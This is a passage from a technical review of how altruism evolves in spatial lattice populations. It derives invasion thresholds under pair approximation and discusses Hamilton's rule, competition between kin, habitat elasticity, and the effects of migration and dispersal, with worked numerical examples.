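The right-hand side becomes infinite at two negative values of λ, −(γ_A + γ_S) and −2γ_A, which divide the number line into three intervals. Within each interval, the left-hand side rises while the right-hand side falls from plus infinity (or a finite limit, in the lowest interval), so each contains exactly one solution. If the two values coincide, that value is itself an eigenvalue. Only the highest interval extends above zero, so two of the eigenvalues are always negative. Their product is positive, so the determinant has the same sign as the leading eigenvalue.

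Rare altruists thus grow if α_A γ_S exceeds α_S γ_A, or

α_A/γ_A > α_S/γ_S.

Each side of the criterion compares how fast a type would fill an empty site with how fast it vacates its own. At the selfish equilibrium, γ_S/α_S equals q_{0|0}, the fraction of an empty site's neighbours that are also empty, so the criterion is equivalent to γ_A/α_A < q_{0|0}. Selfish players hold this fraction at the level where they just replace themselves, and altruists invade if they could replace themselves at a lower level.

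### From birth rates to a benefit-to-cost ratio

Without migration, and with the same death rate d for both types, α_i/γ_i is φb_i/d. The criterion then reduces to b_A > b_S. Since altruists are rare, an average selfish player receives practically no help and b_S equals b_0. Inserting the altruists' birth rate gives

Bφ q_{A|A} > C.

Rare altruists can increase only if the cost is less than the benefit multiplied by the share of altruists among the neighbours of an altruist that has room for an offspring. Stacey arrives at this condition, as do Lion and Gandon, and it has the form of Hamilton's rule if we treat q_{A|A} as relatedness.

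The condition is not yet a prediction, because q_{A|A} is an outcome of the dynamics and not a parameter. At the threshold its value follows from two balances:

1. The number of altruists stays constant, so b_A q_{0|A} = d and q_{0|A} = d/b_A.
2. The number of AA pairs stays constant, so 2β_A p_A0 = 2d p_AA. Dividing by 2d p_A gives q_{A|A} = (b_A/(zd)) q_{0|A}.

Multiplying out, b_A and d cancel, and

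q_{A|A} = 1/z.

An altruist at the threshold therefore has, on average, one altruist among its z neighbours. Counting births and deaths gives the same number. If the altruist population is constant, each altruist has on average one offspring in its lifetime, and each birth creates one connection between neighbouring altruists. A connection lasts half a lifetime on average, since the death of either altruist ends it, so at any moment there is half a connection per altruist. Each connection gives both altruists a neighbour, so the average is one.

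With q_{A|A} = 1/z, the condition becomes Bφ/z > C, or

B/C > z²/(z − 1).

Lion and Gandon attribute this threshold to *The Unit of Selection in Viscous Populations and the Evolution of Altruism*. The threshold is 4.5 for three neighbours per site, 5.33 for four, 7.2 for six and 9.14 for eight. It is always slightly above z + 1, because z²/(z − 1) equals z + 1 + 1/(z − 1). It rises without limit as the number of neighbours grows, which agrees with the result that no benefit is large enough for altruists to invade a well-mixed population.

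The threshold does not depend on b_0 or d, so under pair approximation and without migration, altruists need the same benefit-to-cost ratio in a sparse population as in a crowded one. This is because an altruist in a sparse population has fewer selfish neighbours but still has one altruistic neighbour on average.

The value 1/z is too low, however. The closure set q_{A|0A} to zero, which amounts to assuming that an altruist born into an empty site meets no altruist there except its parent. Lion derives the corresponding relation without the closure for a mutant that is neither better nor worse than the residents. In the notation used here it is

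q_{A|A} = 1/z + φ q_{A|0A}.

The second term counts the altruists, often the newcomer's siblings, already next to the site where it settles. If one in ten such sites on a square lattice had one altruist among its other neighbours, q_{A|0A} would be 1/30, q_{A|A} would be 0.275 instead of 0.25, and the required ratio would be 4.85 instead of 5.33. These figures are illustrative, but omitting the term can only underestimate q_{A|A} and so overestimate the required ratio. Lion and Gandon therefore describe 1/z as a lower bound.

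### Worked eigenvalues

For z = 4 and B = 1, the critical cost from the condition is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The eigenvalues, again with b_0 = 2, d = 1 and m = 0, show how fast altruists grow or decline at costs below and above this value.

Because the matrix and its eigenvector must agree on q_{A|A}, the calculation goes in rounds. For C = 0.1, it might run as follows:

1. Start with the threshold value, q_{A|A} = 0.25. Then b_A = 2 + 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.1 = 2.0875.
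2. With this birth rate, the leading eigenvalue is 0.0363, and the eigenvector gives q_{A|A} = 0.2545.
3. Put 0.2545 back into b_A, which becomes 2.0908. The eigenvalue is now 0.0377, and the eigenvector gives q_{A|A} = 0.2546.

Further rounds change nothing in the first three decimal places. The final matrix has the rows

- −0.977, 1, 1
- 1.023, −2, 0
- 1.045, 0, −2,

and its eigenvalues are 0.038, −2 and −3.01.

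An ordinary linearisation that treated q_{A|A} as zero would go wrong here. The birth rate in the matrix would be 1.9 and the leading eigenvalue would be −0.042, which suggests that the altruists die out. But the eigenvector of that matrix has q_{A|A} = 0.245, which contradicts the assumption that it is zero.

The next table gives the settled values for three costs.

| Quantity | C = 0.1 | C = 0.1875 | C = 0.3 |
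|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists' average birth rate, b_A | 2.091 | 2.000 | 1.883 |
| Empty share of an altruist's neighbours | 0.496 | 0.500 | 0.505 |
| Altruistic share of an altruist's neighbours | 0.255 | 0.250 | 0.244 |
| Selfish share of an altruist's neighbours | 0.249 | 0.250 | 0.251 |
| Growth rate of rare altruists, λ | 0.038 | 0 | −0.049 |

The growth rate must also equal births minus deaths per altruist, b_A q_{0|A} − d. For C = 0.1, this is 2.091 × 0.4963 − 1, again 0.038, so the number of altruists doubles about every 18 lifetimes. For C = 0.3, it halves about every 14 lifetimes. In a well-mixed population, altruists would decline in both cases.

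Altruists that grow have a slightly smaller share of empty sites around them than selfish players, whose share is 0.5. If the altruists' share were also 0.5, their birth rate of 2.091 would give a growth rate of 0.045. Crowding therefore slows the invasion in this example but does not reverse it.

The altruistic share hardly moves across the table. For any growth rate,

q_{A|A} = (2/z)(d + λ)/(2d + λ),

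so it stays close to 1/z as long as λ is small compared with the death rate. A faster-growing type has somewhat more of its own kind around it because its clusters contain more recent births, and death has had less time to separate parents from their offspring.

According to Lion, the eigenvector describes the structure of the invading cluster once the initial fluctuations have died away. *The Unit of Selection in Viscous Populations and the Evolution of Altruism* further argues that the cluster is the unit of selection, because the invasion condition depends on the properties of clusters. The algebra does not require this interpretation, since λ is still the growth rate per altruist and the cluster affects it only through the average altruist's neighbours.

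### What a positive λ leaves open

Le Galliard and colleagues divide an invasion into three phases. First, a single mutant's descendants build up the local structure described by the eigenvector. The mutants then spread while this structure persists and the residents remain near their equilibrium, and λ is the mutants' growth rate in this phase only. Finally, the mutants become common and displace the residents.

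The outcome of the first phase depends largely on chance. A lone altruist does worse on average than the selfish players around it, so it needs luck to leave enough offspring nearby. Le Galliard and colleagues add that it is more likely to die out if it arises where selfish players are unusually dense.

For a well-mixed population, Ferrière and Le Galliard give the approximate chance that a single mutant's line escapes early extinction. It is zero if the growth rate is negative, and otherwise the growth rate divided by the birth rate. With a growth rate of 0.038 and about 1.04 successful births per lifetime, the chance would be a little under 4 per cent. This is only a rough guide for an altruist on a lattice, whose expected growth rate is negative until it has altruistic neighbours. Even so, most mutants can clearly be lost when λ is positive.

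Even a type whose advantage does not depend on its neighbors can fail in this way. In *Invasive advance of an advantageous mutation*, O'Malley, Basham and colleagues simulated a lattice population in which rare mutations produced a type with a higher birth rate everywhere and the same death rate. Clusters below a critical radius tended to shrink, and larger ones tended to grow. If mutations were very rare or the lattice was small, a single cluster usually took over the whole lattice, and the standard deviation of the time until takeover was about equal to its mean. When many clusters grew at once, the course of the takeover was nearly predictable. λ is therefore most useful for large populations in which the mutation arises repeatedly, or for describing the average over many attempts.

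A positive λ also does not show whether altruists replace the selfish players or coexist with them. Determining that requires at least the opposite test, in which a few selfish players enter a population of altruists at equilibrium. *Invasion, polymorphic equilibria and fixation of a mutant social allele* (2012) treats the two tests separately for populations divided into groups, and obtains the second condition by exchanging the roles of the types. Both types persist if each can invade the other, while the type already present remains if neither can.

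In the lattice model without migration, the opposite test has a simple answer. The selfish players grow if their birth rate exceeds the altruists', that is, if

C > Bφ(q_{A|A} − q_{A|S}).

Counting births and deaths as before shows that, at the threshold, a rare selfish player has one selfish neighbour on average. The two types also have equally many empty sites around them, so the difference in brackets is exactly 1/z. The selfish players' critical cost is therefore Bφ/z, the same as for the altruists' invasion. For B = 1 and C = 0.1, rare selfish players decline at a rate of about 0.031, so pair approximation predicts that altruists replace selfish players rather than coexist with them. Altruists on their own would hold half of the sites, compared with 40 per cent for the selfish population.

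Le Galliard and colleagues solved the full pair equations numerically with exactly these values and followed the invasion through all three phases. The altruists displaced the selfish players within about 300 units of time. This confirms that, under the pair equations, the altruists keep spreading once they are no longer rare. The calculation uses the same closure as λ, however, so it does not test that closure.

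Finally, an eigenvalue describes only small departures from one equilibrium, and a population may have another stable state that small departures cannot reach. Le Galliard and colleagues found such cases among altruists that bear a high cost and provide a great deal of help. They call altruism obligate if a very sparse population of altruists would shrink even without competitors, because its members bear the cost but rarely meet. With b_0 = 2, d = 1 and no migration, this happens if C exceeds 1. Such a population dies out unless it starts above a critical density, at which its members receive enough help to make up for the cost. A test that begins with a few altruists therefore cannot detect the state in which they persist, however large B is in the dense population.

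## What the assortment term measures, and how competition between neighbours enters

Without migration, rare altruists invade if Bφq_{A|A} > C. This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, which requires benefit times relatedness to exceed cost. Stacey cautions that the match is exact only if we call φq_{A|A} "relatedness". But φ can just as well be grouped with the benefit, since φB is the most that help can add to the birth rate of a parent with room for an offspring. In that case, q_{A|A} alone takes the place of relatedness.

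### Relatedness as a product of births and deaths

In *The Unit of Selection in Viscous Populations and the Evolution of Altruism*, van Baalen and Rand stress that relatedness in their model depends on how individuals are born, disperse and die. It is therefore not a genetic constant like the values Hamilton derived from pedigrees, such as one half for full siblings. Reproduction in the model is asexual, so parent and offspring are genetically identical, yet the threshold value q_{A|A} = 1/z is only 1/4 on a square lattice. This is because q_{A|A} averages over all the sites around an altruist, including those that are empty or hold selfish players.

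van Baalen and Rand also regard the cluster, not the individual, as the unit of selection. In slides for a later talk, van Baalen (2014) called clusters the "unit of adaptation" instead and described "unit of selection" as a confusing term. Lion and Gandon prefer to interpret the invasion condition as kin selection, which makes it easier to compare with models of other population structures.

### Assortment when altruists are common

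The condition so far applies to rare altruists, which selfish players hardly ever meet. Once altruists are common, selfish players also receive help, and the condition depends on the assortment, q_{A|A} − q_{A|S}. Lion and Gandon show how it relates to the usual genetic measure. They assume weak selection, so local densities are close to those of a neutral model, in which the two types have the same birth and death rates.

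Let h = d/b_0 be the share of a player's neighbouring sites that are empty at equilibrium. In the neutral model, h is the same for both types. Let f again be the share of altruists among all individuals, and let f_AA be the share of neighbouring pairs of individuals in which both are altruists.

1. A fraction 1 − h of an altruist's neighbouring sites are occupied, and a fraction f_AA/f of the occupants are altruists. Hence q_{A|A} = (1 − h) f_AA/f.
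2. For a selfish player, the corresponding fraction of occupants is (f − f_AA)/(1 − f). Hence q_{A|S} = (1 − h)(f − f_AA)/(1 − f).
3. Subtracting the second from the first gives q_{A|A} − q_{A|S} = (1 − h) r, where r = (f_AA − f²)/(f − f²).

The quantity r is a standard measure of genetic relatedness between neighbours. Its numerator is the excess of altruist pairs over the number expected if neighbours were matched at random, and its denominator is the largest possible excess. It is 0 if neighbours are no more alike than random individuals and 1 if they are always of the same type. Assortment is therefore relatedness multiplied by the chance that a neighbouring site is occupied.

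Under pair approximation and without migration, the assortment is 1/z at any frequency. In the running example with z = 4, b_0 = 2 and d = 1, half of the neighbouring sites are occupied, so r = 1/2. If half of the individuals are altruists, q_{A|A} is 0.375 and q_{A|S} is 0.125. If nine in ten are altruists, they are 0.475 and 0.225. The difference is 0.25, or 1/z, in both cases. Under weak selection, altruists that can invade therefore keep their advantage as they become common, which agrees with the earlier finding that rare selfish players cannot invade them.

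### The ecological cost of helping

Altruists that breed faster also fill the sites around them. To see how much this costs them, take the difference between the growth rates of the two types, b_A q_{0|A} − b_S q_{0|S}. If the types differ only slightly, it is approximately

h(b_A − b_S) − b_0(q_{0|S} − q_{0|A}).

The first term is the difference in birth rates, multiplied by the chance that an attempt to reproduce reaches an empty site. The second measures the births that altruists lose because they have fewer empty sites around them than selfish players do.

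Lion and Gandon calculate this cost from the pair equations. Without migration, they obtain

ecological cost = (q_{A|A} − q_{A|S}) × (b_A − b_S) × h/(1 + h).

They leave out a further term for the effect of altruism on empty sites two steps away, because they expect it to be weaker. The closure makes that term zero. Expanding the previous section's invasion matrix to first order gives the same cost, with an assortment of 1/z.

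The cost is proportional to b_A − b_S because altruists crowd themselves only to the extent that they breed faster. It is also proportional to the assortment, and Lion and Gandon therefore interpret it as competition between kin. Subtracting it from the first term leaves

growth-rate difference = h(b_A − b_S) × [1 − (q_{A|A} − q_{A|S})/(1 + h)].

The factor in square brackets is always positive, since the assortment cannot exceed 1. Crowding therefore changes how fast altruists spread but not whether they spread, and the condition remains b_A > b_S, or

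Bφ(q_{A|A} − q_{A|S}) > C.

In the running example with B = 1 and C = 0.1, the ecological cost is 0.008, about a sixth of the growth rate altruists would have without the crowding. With C = 0.3, altruists breed more slowly than selfish players and have slightly more empty sites around them, so the ecological cost is negative, but this benefit is too small for them to invade.

This result holds only if the cost and the benefit both affect births, because crowding then scales both equally. Help that prevents deaths affects site occupancy differently.

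The factor h also weakens selection in a fuller habitat. If b_0 rises from 2 to 10, the empty share of a player's neighbours falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the same difference in birth rates has less than a fifth of its former effect on growth.

### When competition cancels the benefit completely

In other models, competition between relatives can stop altruists from spreading, not just slow them down. Taylor set out to explain a simulation in which females bred on a grid, helped their neighbours and had offspring that settled nearby. However far the offspring dispersed, altruism spread only if it gave the altruist herself a net benefit, as in a well-mixed population, because patches of altruists could not export their extra offspring to the rest of the landscape.

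Taylor's own model replaces the grid with a very large number of patches, each with exactly N breeding females. A female can pay a cost c, measured in offspring, to give a benefit b to every female on her patch, including herself. The adults then die. Each offspring stays on its patch with probability s or moves to a distant one, and on every patch the offspring compete for the N breeding places. In the asexual case, let R be the average relatedness of a female to an offspring born on her patch, her own offspring included. The effects of helping, weighted by relatedness, are these:

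- The altruist loses c offspring of her own, with relatedness 1.
- Her patch gains Nb offspring, with average relatedness R.
- A fraction s of the Nb − c additional offspring stay and displace as many competitors. A fraction s of those competitors were also born on the patch and have relatedness R, so the loss is s²(Nb − c)R.

Altruism spreads if the sum is positive:

Nb(R − s²R) > c(1 − s²R).

Relatedness itself depends on s. Two offspring born on the same patch have the same mother with probability 1/N. Otherwise their mothers were both born on that patch with probability s², and the relatedness between the mothers is then R. Hence

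R = 1/N + (1 − 1/N)s²R,

which rearranges to N(R − s²R) = 1 − s²R. Inserting this into the condition leaves b > c, so the altruist's own share of the benefit must exceed her cost. Help to the other females has no effect on the outcome.

The table shows the calculation for patches of four females. The last two columns give the total benefit, Nb, that altruists need for each unit of cost.

| Share of offspring that stay, s | Relatedness on the patch, R | Relatedness to an average competitor, s²R | Needed if competition is ignored | Needed with competition |
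|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 3.25 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 1.57 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 1.06 | 4 |

As more offspring stay at home, an altruist becomes more closely related to the other females on its patch, but also to the competitors that the additional offspring displace. The other females are exactly as related to the altruist as an average competitor is. Hamilton's rule therefore still works if we measure relatedness against the competitors instead of the whole population, which makes the altruist's relatedness to the other females zero.

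The remaining term, b − c, is the altruist's return from its own behaviour. Fletcher and Doebeli (2009) make the same separation in their table of group payoffs, which lists what each player receives from its own act apart from what it receives from others. Altruists in the lattice model do not help themselves and so get no such return, which means that an exact cancellation in that model would rule out altruism altogether.

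Taylor shows that the result also holds for sexual reproduction, whether males have two sets of chromosomes, as females do, or only one. The timing of the help matters more. If each female has k offspring that help each other just before they disperse, the total benefit must still exceed N times the cost. But the benefit is now divided among kN individuals, so each needs to receive only a little more than 1/k of the cost. Such help is clearly altruistic, and it can spread because many of its beneficiaries leave before they compete.

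Whitlock and Van Dyken object that the cancellation is not exact even in Taylor's model. Relatedness within a patch depends on the patch's effective size, the number of equally successful females that would produce the same relatedness, whereas the benefit is divided among the females actually present. If some females leave far more offspring than others, the effective size is smaller than N, and patch-mates are more closely related than Taylor's equation for R implies. Altruism can then spread, and it spreads more easily when fewer offspring disperse.

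Taylor's equations give a rough estimate of the effect. If a patch has four females but an effective size of two, the total benefit needed per unit of cost falls from 4 to about 3.4 when half of the offspring stay, and to about 2.7 when nine in ten stay. The objection thus makes the cancellation a special case, but competition still removes much of the advantage, since with nine in ten staying the ratio would be only about 1.3 if relatedness alone mattered.

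### What empty sites change

The cancellation depends on a fixed number of breeding places. Grafen and Archetti (2008) call a population inelastic if its total size is fixed. In such a population, each additional offspring that survives must replace another individual. Empty sites relax this assumption because an additional offspring can settle in one, and the population can grow.

Taylor's *Inclusive fitness in a homogeneous environment*, also from 1992, extended the argument to a lattice of annual plants and defined elasticity precisely. The elasticity, e, is the percentage rise in the chance that a site is occupied when one per cent more seeds arrive there. On a uniform lattice, his equations weight a neighbour's gain by e times its relatedness. When e = 0, help to neighbours again has no effect on selection, however close the kinship, but part of the kinship benefit remains for any positive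 e.

Taylor doubted that elasticity could last in any one place, since an expanding patch eventually fills up, but in the lattice model used here, deaths keep opening new sites everywhere. Individuals in this model also live through many births and deaths around them, unlike annual plants, so Taylor's e cannot be inserted directly into the invasion condition. Altruists can also escape the cancellation in a full habitat, depending on whether a birth or a death comes first.

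Lion and Gandon find that having more empty sites does not favour altruism if altruists bear the full cost C even when they have no neighbours. More empty sites raise the genetic relatedness r, because the neighbours that remain are more likely to be kin, but they also leave fewer neighbours to help. Under pair approximation the two effects cancel, so the assortment stays at 1/z.

The result changes if altruists incur C only when they have neighbours, as animals do when they groom each other. An altruist with room for an offspring then incurs only φ(1 − h)C on average. If we write the assortment as (1 − h)r, the condition becomes φB(1 − h)r > φ(1 − h)C, which simplifies to Br > C. This is Hamilton's rule in its usual form, with r as genetic relatedness. For four neighbours per site and d = 1, the required ratios are as follows.

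| Birth rate, b_0 | Occupied share of neighbours | Genetic relatedness, r | B/C needed, cost always paid | B/C needed, cost paid only in company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 5.33 | 3.60 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 5.33 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.33 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 5.33 | 1.33 |

At the edge of extinction, the ratio in the last column approaches 1. Whether empty habitat favours altruism therefore depends on a detail of physiology or behaviour. Bacteria that constantly release a useful substance bear the cost whether or not they have neighbours, so they belong in the fourth column. Lion and Gandon add that if organisms adjust their help to the local density, the evolution of that ability also needs explaining.

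### Does the condition explain altruism?

An inequality that resembles Hamilton's rule may describe the spread of altruism without explaining it. Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, distinguish several versions of the rule, including a general one that is always true and an approximate one that assumes weak selection. A common method for the general version estimates the costs and benefits by statistical regression on the observed fitness of individuals. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* points out that this method does not allow for violations, so a test that relies on it is meaningless. The lattice condition can be tested by simulation, because B and C are parameters fixed beforehand and altruists can fail to spread even when the condition predicts that they will.

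A more serious objection, which Stacey quotes from Simon, Fletcher and Doebeli, is that a rule like Hamilton's shows whether the present assortment is sufficient, but not how it arose. In *Hamilton's Rule in Multi-level Selection Models* (2012), they studied cooperators and defectors in groups of varying size, where whole groups as well as individuals could be born and die. They derived inequalities similar to Hamilton's that correctly predicted the current direction of selection but not the long-term outcome. Births and deaths at both levels kept changing the assortment, so the favoured type could switch repeatedly between cooperators and defectors. Predicting those changes in assortment required a separate equation.

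Damore and Gore (2012), in *Understanding Microbial Cooperation*, prefer the word "assortment" to "relatedness", because readers easily take "relatedness" to mean the share of the genome two individuals have in common, although every valid definition also refers to the rest of the population. Damore and Gore also warn that very general equations can have little predictive power, and recommend modelling the specific system directly.

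The pair equations meet much of this criticism because they are such a model and include the missing equation. Let D stand for the assortment. Under weak selection and without migration, the equations for AA and AS pairs give

dD/dt = 2d(1/z − D).

The first term comes from births, which place offspring next to parents of the same type, and the second from deaths, which separate them. If altruists start out scattered at random, D is zero at first and then follows

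D = (1/z)(1 − e^(−2dt)),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms. With z = 4, B = 1 and C = 0.1, altruists need an assortment of C/(Bφ) = 0.133. They reach it after 0.38 of an average lifetime, which agrees with the earlier example of scattered altruists. At the start, a rule that used the current assortment would correctly predict a decline. Only the equation for D shows that the decline will soon reverse.

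This reply applies only to this model. The equation for D relies on the closure and omits the births and deaths of whole groups, which helped cause the reversals that Simon and colleagues found. It also describes only one life cycle. If individuals move as well as reproduce, neighbours can separate without either dying, and the assortment no longer settles at 1/z.

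## How migration changes the condition

Migration separates neighbours and so lowers the share of an altruist's neighbours who are also altruists. Altruism then needs a larger benefit to make up for its cost. Under pair approximation, relief from crowding never determines whether altruists can invade, although migration might help them by moving some out of neighbourhoods that their own help has filled.

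### The types still compete on birth rates

Stacey sets the migration rate to zero before reducing the invasion criterion to b_A > b_S. This step is unnecessary if both types have the same death rate d and migration rate m. Altruists invade if α_A/γ_A exceeds α_S/γ_S, where α_i = φ(b_i + m) and γ_i = d + φ m q_{0|i}. At the threshold, births balance deaths for both types, so q_{0|i} = d/b_i and

α_i/γ_i = φ b_i(b_i + m)/(d(b_i + φm)).

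An equivalent form is

α_i/γ_i = (φ/d) × [b_i + (m/z) × b_i/(b_i + φm)].

Both terms in the square brackets rise with b_i, so the two types can do equally well only if their birth rates are equal. Altruists therefore invade if b_A > b_S, that is, if Bφq_{A|A} > C, which is the same condition as without migration. Only q_{A|A} in this condition depends on m.

In Le Galliard and colleagues' calculations, competition for space had a negligible effect on the evolution of altruism at every level of mobility, so movement could do little to help altruists by relieving it. They had expected some movement to help altruists export the benefits of their help.

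### Assortment and the new threshold

The value of q_{A|A} again follows from the balance of AA pairs, which now also end when either altruist moves away. Each altruist thus leaves the pair at rate γ_A instead of d. Since b_A = b_0 at the threshold,

q_{A|A} = (β_A/γ_A) q_{0|A} = b_0/(z(b_0 + φm)).

Lion and Gandon obtain the same expression for the assortment when altruists are common, provided that selection is weak. Inserting it into the invasion condition gives

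B/C > [z²/(z − 1)](1 + φm/b_0).

Multiplied out, the right-hand side is z²/(z − 1) + z m/b_0. The ratio m/b_0 has a simple meaning. A player attempts to move at rate m, a fraction d/b_0 of its attempts reach an empty site, and it lives for 1/d on average. It therefore moves m/b_0 times in its life, and each move per lifetime adds z to the required benefit-to-cost ratio. For z = 4 and b_0 = 2, the values are these:

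| Migration rate, m | Moves per lifetime | Altruistic share of an altruist's neighbours | B/C needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 5.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.143 | 9.33 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.029 | 45.3 |

With d = 1, the density of the selfish population rises only from 0.40 to 0.49 between the top and bottom rows, while the required ratio rises more than eightfold. Two selfish populations can therefore have similar densities even though altruists need a much higher ratio to invade one than the other.

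As m tends to infinity, q_{A|A} tends to zero and the required ratio tends to infinity. Altruists still have offspring next to them, but migration separates parent and offspring almost immediately, so an altruist's neighbours become a random sample of the population. This is the well-mixed case, in which no benefit is large enough for altruists to invade.

In the running example, with B = 1 and C = 0.1, altruists can invade only if m is below 2.33, or about 1.2 moves per lifetime. Unlike the threshold without migration, this limit depends on the birth rate. If b_0 is 10 instead of 2, a migration rate of 2 raises the required ratio only from 5.33 to 6.13, because the habitat is so full that most attempts to move fail.

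These thresholds are probably too high. When an altruist steps away from another altruist, the site it leaves is empty and lies next to both of them. Either can move back into it or place an offspring there, which brings the two lineages together again. The closure leaves this out by setting q_{A|0A} to zero, so it overstates how much a single step separates relatives.

However, the direction of migration's effect does not depend on the closure. *Microbial Communication, Cooperation and Cheating* simulated bacteria whose cooperation benefits their neighbourhood only if enough neighbours cooperate. When cooperation was costly, selection favoured it only at very low dispersal rates. If the benefit required six cooperators, cooperation failed even without dispersal, because successful neighbourhoods broke up faster than they formed.

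### The more mobile type gains

If two types have equal birth and death rates but different migration rates, the more mobile type invades, because the term (m/z) × b_i/(b_i + φm) in the same expression for α_i/γ_i rises with m. An offspring is born next to its parent and takes up space that the parent could have used for further offspring. If either moves away, both are likely to have more room.

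This advantage can outweigh a considerable loss of fertility. For z = 4, d = 1 and immobile residents with a birth rate of 2, a type with a migration rate of 2 can invade if its birth rate is above 1.73. But even extreme mobility helps a type no more than multiplying an immobile type's birth rate by z/(z − 1) would, which is an increase of one third on a square lattice.

Selection can therefore favour mobility even though mobility undermines altruism. However, dispersal can occur alongside a high overall level of cooperation if selfish individuals are the ones that leave. In the model in *The coevolution of cooperation and dispersal in social groups*, some cheats specialise in dispersal. They take on the risks of the journey, and their departure spares the group they would otherwise have exploited.

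### Mobility and the level of altruism that evolves

Le Galliard and colleagues treat altruism as a quantity that can evolve by small steps, whereas the models so far have treated it as all or nothing. An individual that invests u in altruism adds u/z to the birth rate of each neighbour and lowers its own. This reduction may rise in proportion to u, or faster, or more slowly. Each unit of mobility also lowers the individual's birth rate by a fixed amount.

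If the cost is proportional to the investment, there is a critical mobility below which altruism invades a selfish population and keeps increasing, and above which small amounts of altruism disappear. With four neighbours, a cost of one tenth of the investment and a birth-rate loss of 0.1 per unit of mobility, their formula gives a critical mobility of about 2.1, slightly below the 2.33 found above for free movement. If the cost is a fifth of the investment, altruism cannot invade at any mobility, as the threshold of 5.33 implies.

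When the cost of altruism rises faster than the investment, a little altruism can always evolve, because small investments have almost no cost. How far investment then increases depends on mobility. In the paper's example of a steeply rising cost, the equations give a final investment of about 3.5 for immobile individuals and about 2.0 for a migration rate of 6. Simulations of individuals confirmed this decline.

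If the cost accelerates only slowly, the outcome can depend on the population's initial investment in altruism. At a migration rate of 15, simulated populations that started with an investment of 5 became almost selfish, and those that started at 15 became highly altruistic. When they started at 8 or 10, investment rose in some runs and fell in others. This happens because altruism and crowding reinforce each other. More altruistic populations fill more of the sites around each individual, so fewer attempts to move succeed and relatives stay together for longer. This raises q_{A|A}, which favours still more altruism.

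When small initial investments in altruism reduce fitness disproportionately, altruism can invade a selfish population only through a large mutation. Higher mobility lengthens the wait for a successful mutation. If altruism declines in a highly mobile population that depends on it, the population may die out.

These results treat mobility as fixed. *Adaptive Evolution of Social Traits* (Le Galliard, Ferrière and Dieckmann, 2005) lets it evolve together with altruism. Selection on mobility then depends on how much fertility a mover loses and how much open space it gains around it. An additional empty site provides room for an offspring but takes the place of a possible helper, so the value of moving depends on how altruistic the population is.

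The cost of mobility influences whether altruism replaces selfishness and how quickly. The cost of altruism determines whether mobility falls before altruism rises or altruism rises first. Populations with higher stable levels of altruism can also be more mobile. Le Galliard and colleagues expect this pattern in comparisons between populations that differ in life history or in the constraints on their mobility. A positive correlation between altruism and mobility in nature would therefore not refute the invasion condition, which compares different migration rates with everything else held constant.

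### Migration that responds to surroundings

All players in the lattice model attempt to move at the same rate wherever they are. Many organisms are more likely to leave a crowded place, and this can reverse the effect of migration on altruism.

*Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* (Kanwal and Gardner, 2022) starts from a population much like Taylor's, with a fixed number N of breeders on each patch. Altruists raise the survival of the young on their patch at a cost to their own. The survivors may then leave for another patch, and a fraction of these migrants die on the way. If everyone leaves with the same probability, altruism requires B/C > N. This is Taylor's cancellation, and the paper shows that it holds even when some migrants die.

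If individuals can respond to density, selection favours a rule under which every patch keeps the same number of young and the surplus leaves. Helping then increases the number of emigrants without increasing competition at home. For patches of four breeders, the paper's formulas give the following values.

| Share of emigrants that die | Share of young that leave | B/C needed, fixed probability | B/C needed, response to density |
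|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 4 | 3.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 4 | 2.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 4 | 1.90 |

When dispersal is more dangerous, more young stay at home and are more closely related to each other. This now favours altruism because the extra competition is gone. Kanwal and Gardner checked this with 25 simulations of 50,000 breeders each, in which dispersal and altruism evolved together for 20,000 generations. Populations with less dispersal again had more scope for altruism.

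The opposite response, staying where density is high, made altruism harder to evolve in their model. Players on the lattice behave similarly, because those in full neighbourhoods have nowhere to go. But the effect differs, because the lattice has no fixed number of breeding places and staying together raises assortment.

Migration may also depend on the behaviour of those nearby. Kroumi (2025), in *Sensitivity-Driven Migration and the Evolution of Cooperation in Multi-Player Games*, studies a population divided into many groups, in which the offspring of defectors migrate with a constant probability. The offspring of cooperators have an additional probability of migrating, proportional to (1 − y)^g, where y is the share of cooperators in the parent's group. If g is small, even a few defectors prompt them to leave, but if g is large, they leave only when defectors are very common.

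When baseline migration is low and selection is weak, this behaviour raises a cooperator's fixation probability if g is below 2 and lowers it if g is above 2. The effect disappears when baseline migration is high. Kroumi attributes the benefit to cooperators escaping defectors and clustering in better groups.

The equations suggest instead that migration helps cooperators by sparing other cooperators. An offspring that stays replaces a random member of its own group, and one that migrates replaces a random member of another group. Migrating therefore helps cooperators only if the home group has more cooperators than the average group, because the migrant is then more likely to replace a defector than if it had stayed. The more mobile type on the lattice gains in a similar way, by leaving space for its own kind. Cooperators that leave only the worst groups give up places they could have taken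 from defectors.

While cooperators are rare, additional migration helps them at any g, because almost any group that contains a cooperator has more than the average share of them. According to the same equations, additional migration stops helping once cooperators make up 1/(1 + g) of the population. The limit of g = 2 therefore applies to their chance of taking over the whole population, not to their initial increase.

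### Dispersal experiments with bacteria

Experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* could test some of these ideas. Its cells release siderophores, molecules that bind iron. Other cells can then take up the siderophores along with the iron. Cooperators use resources to make siderophores, while cheats use those of others without making their own.

*Limited dispersal, budding dispersal, and cooperation* (2009) compared patterns of dispersal in this species. Relatively limited dispersal made interacting cells more closely related, but it did not favour cooperation because it also made relatives compete more for resources. This agrees with Taylor's cancellation rather than with the lattice condition, under which less movement should help cooperation. Cooperation gained an advantage when cells dispersed in groups (budding dispersal).

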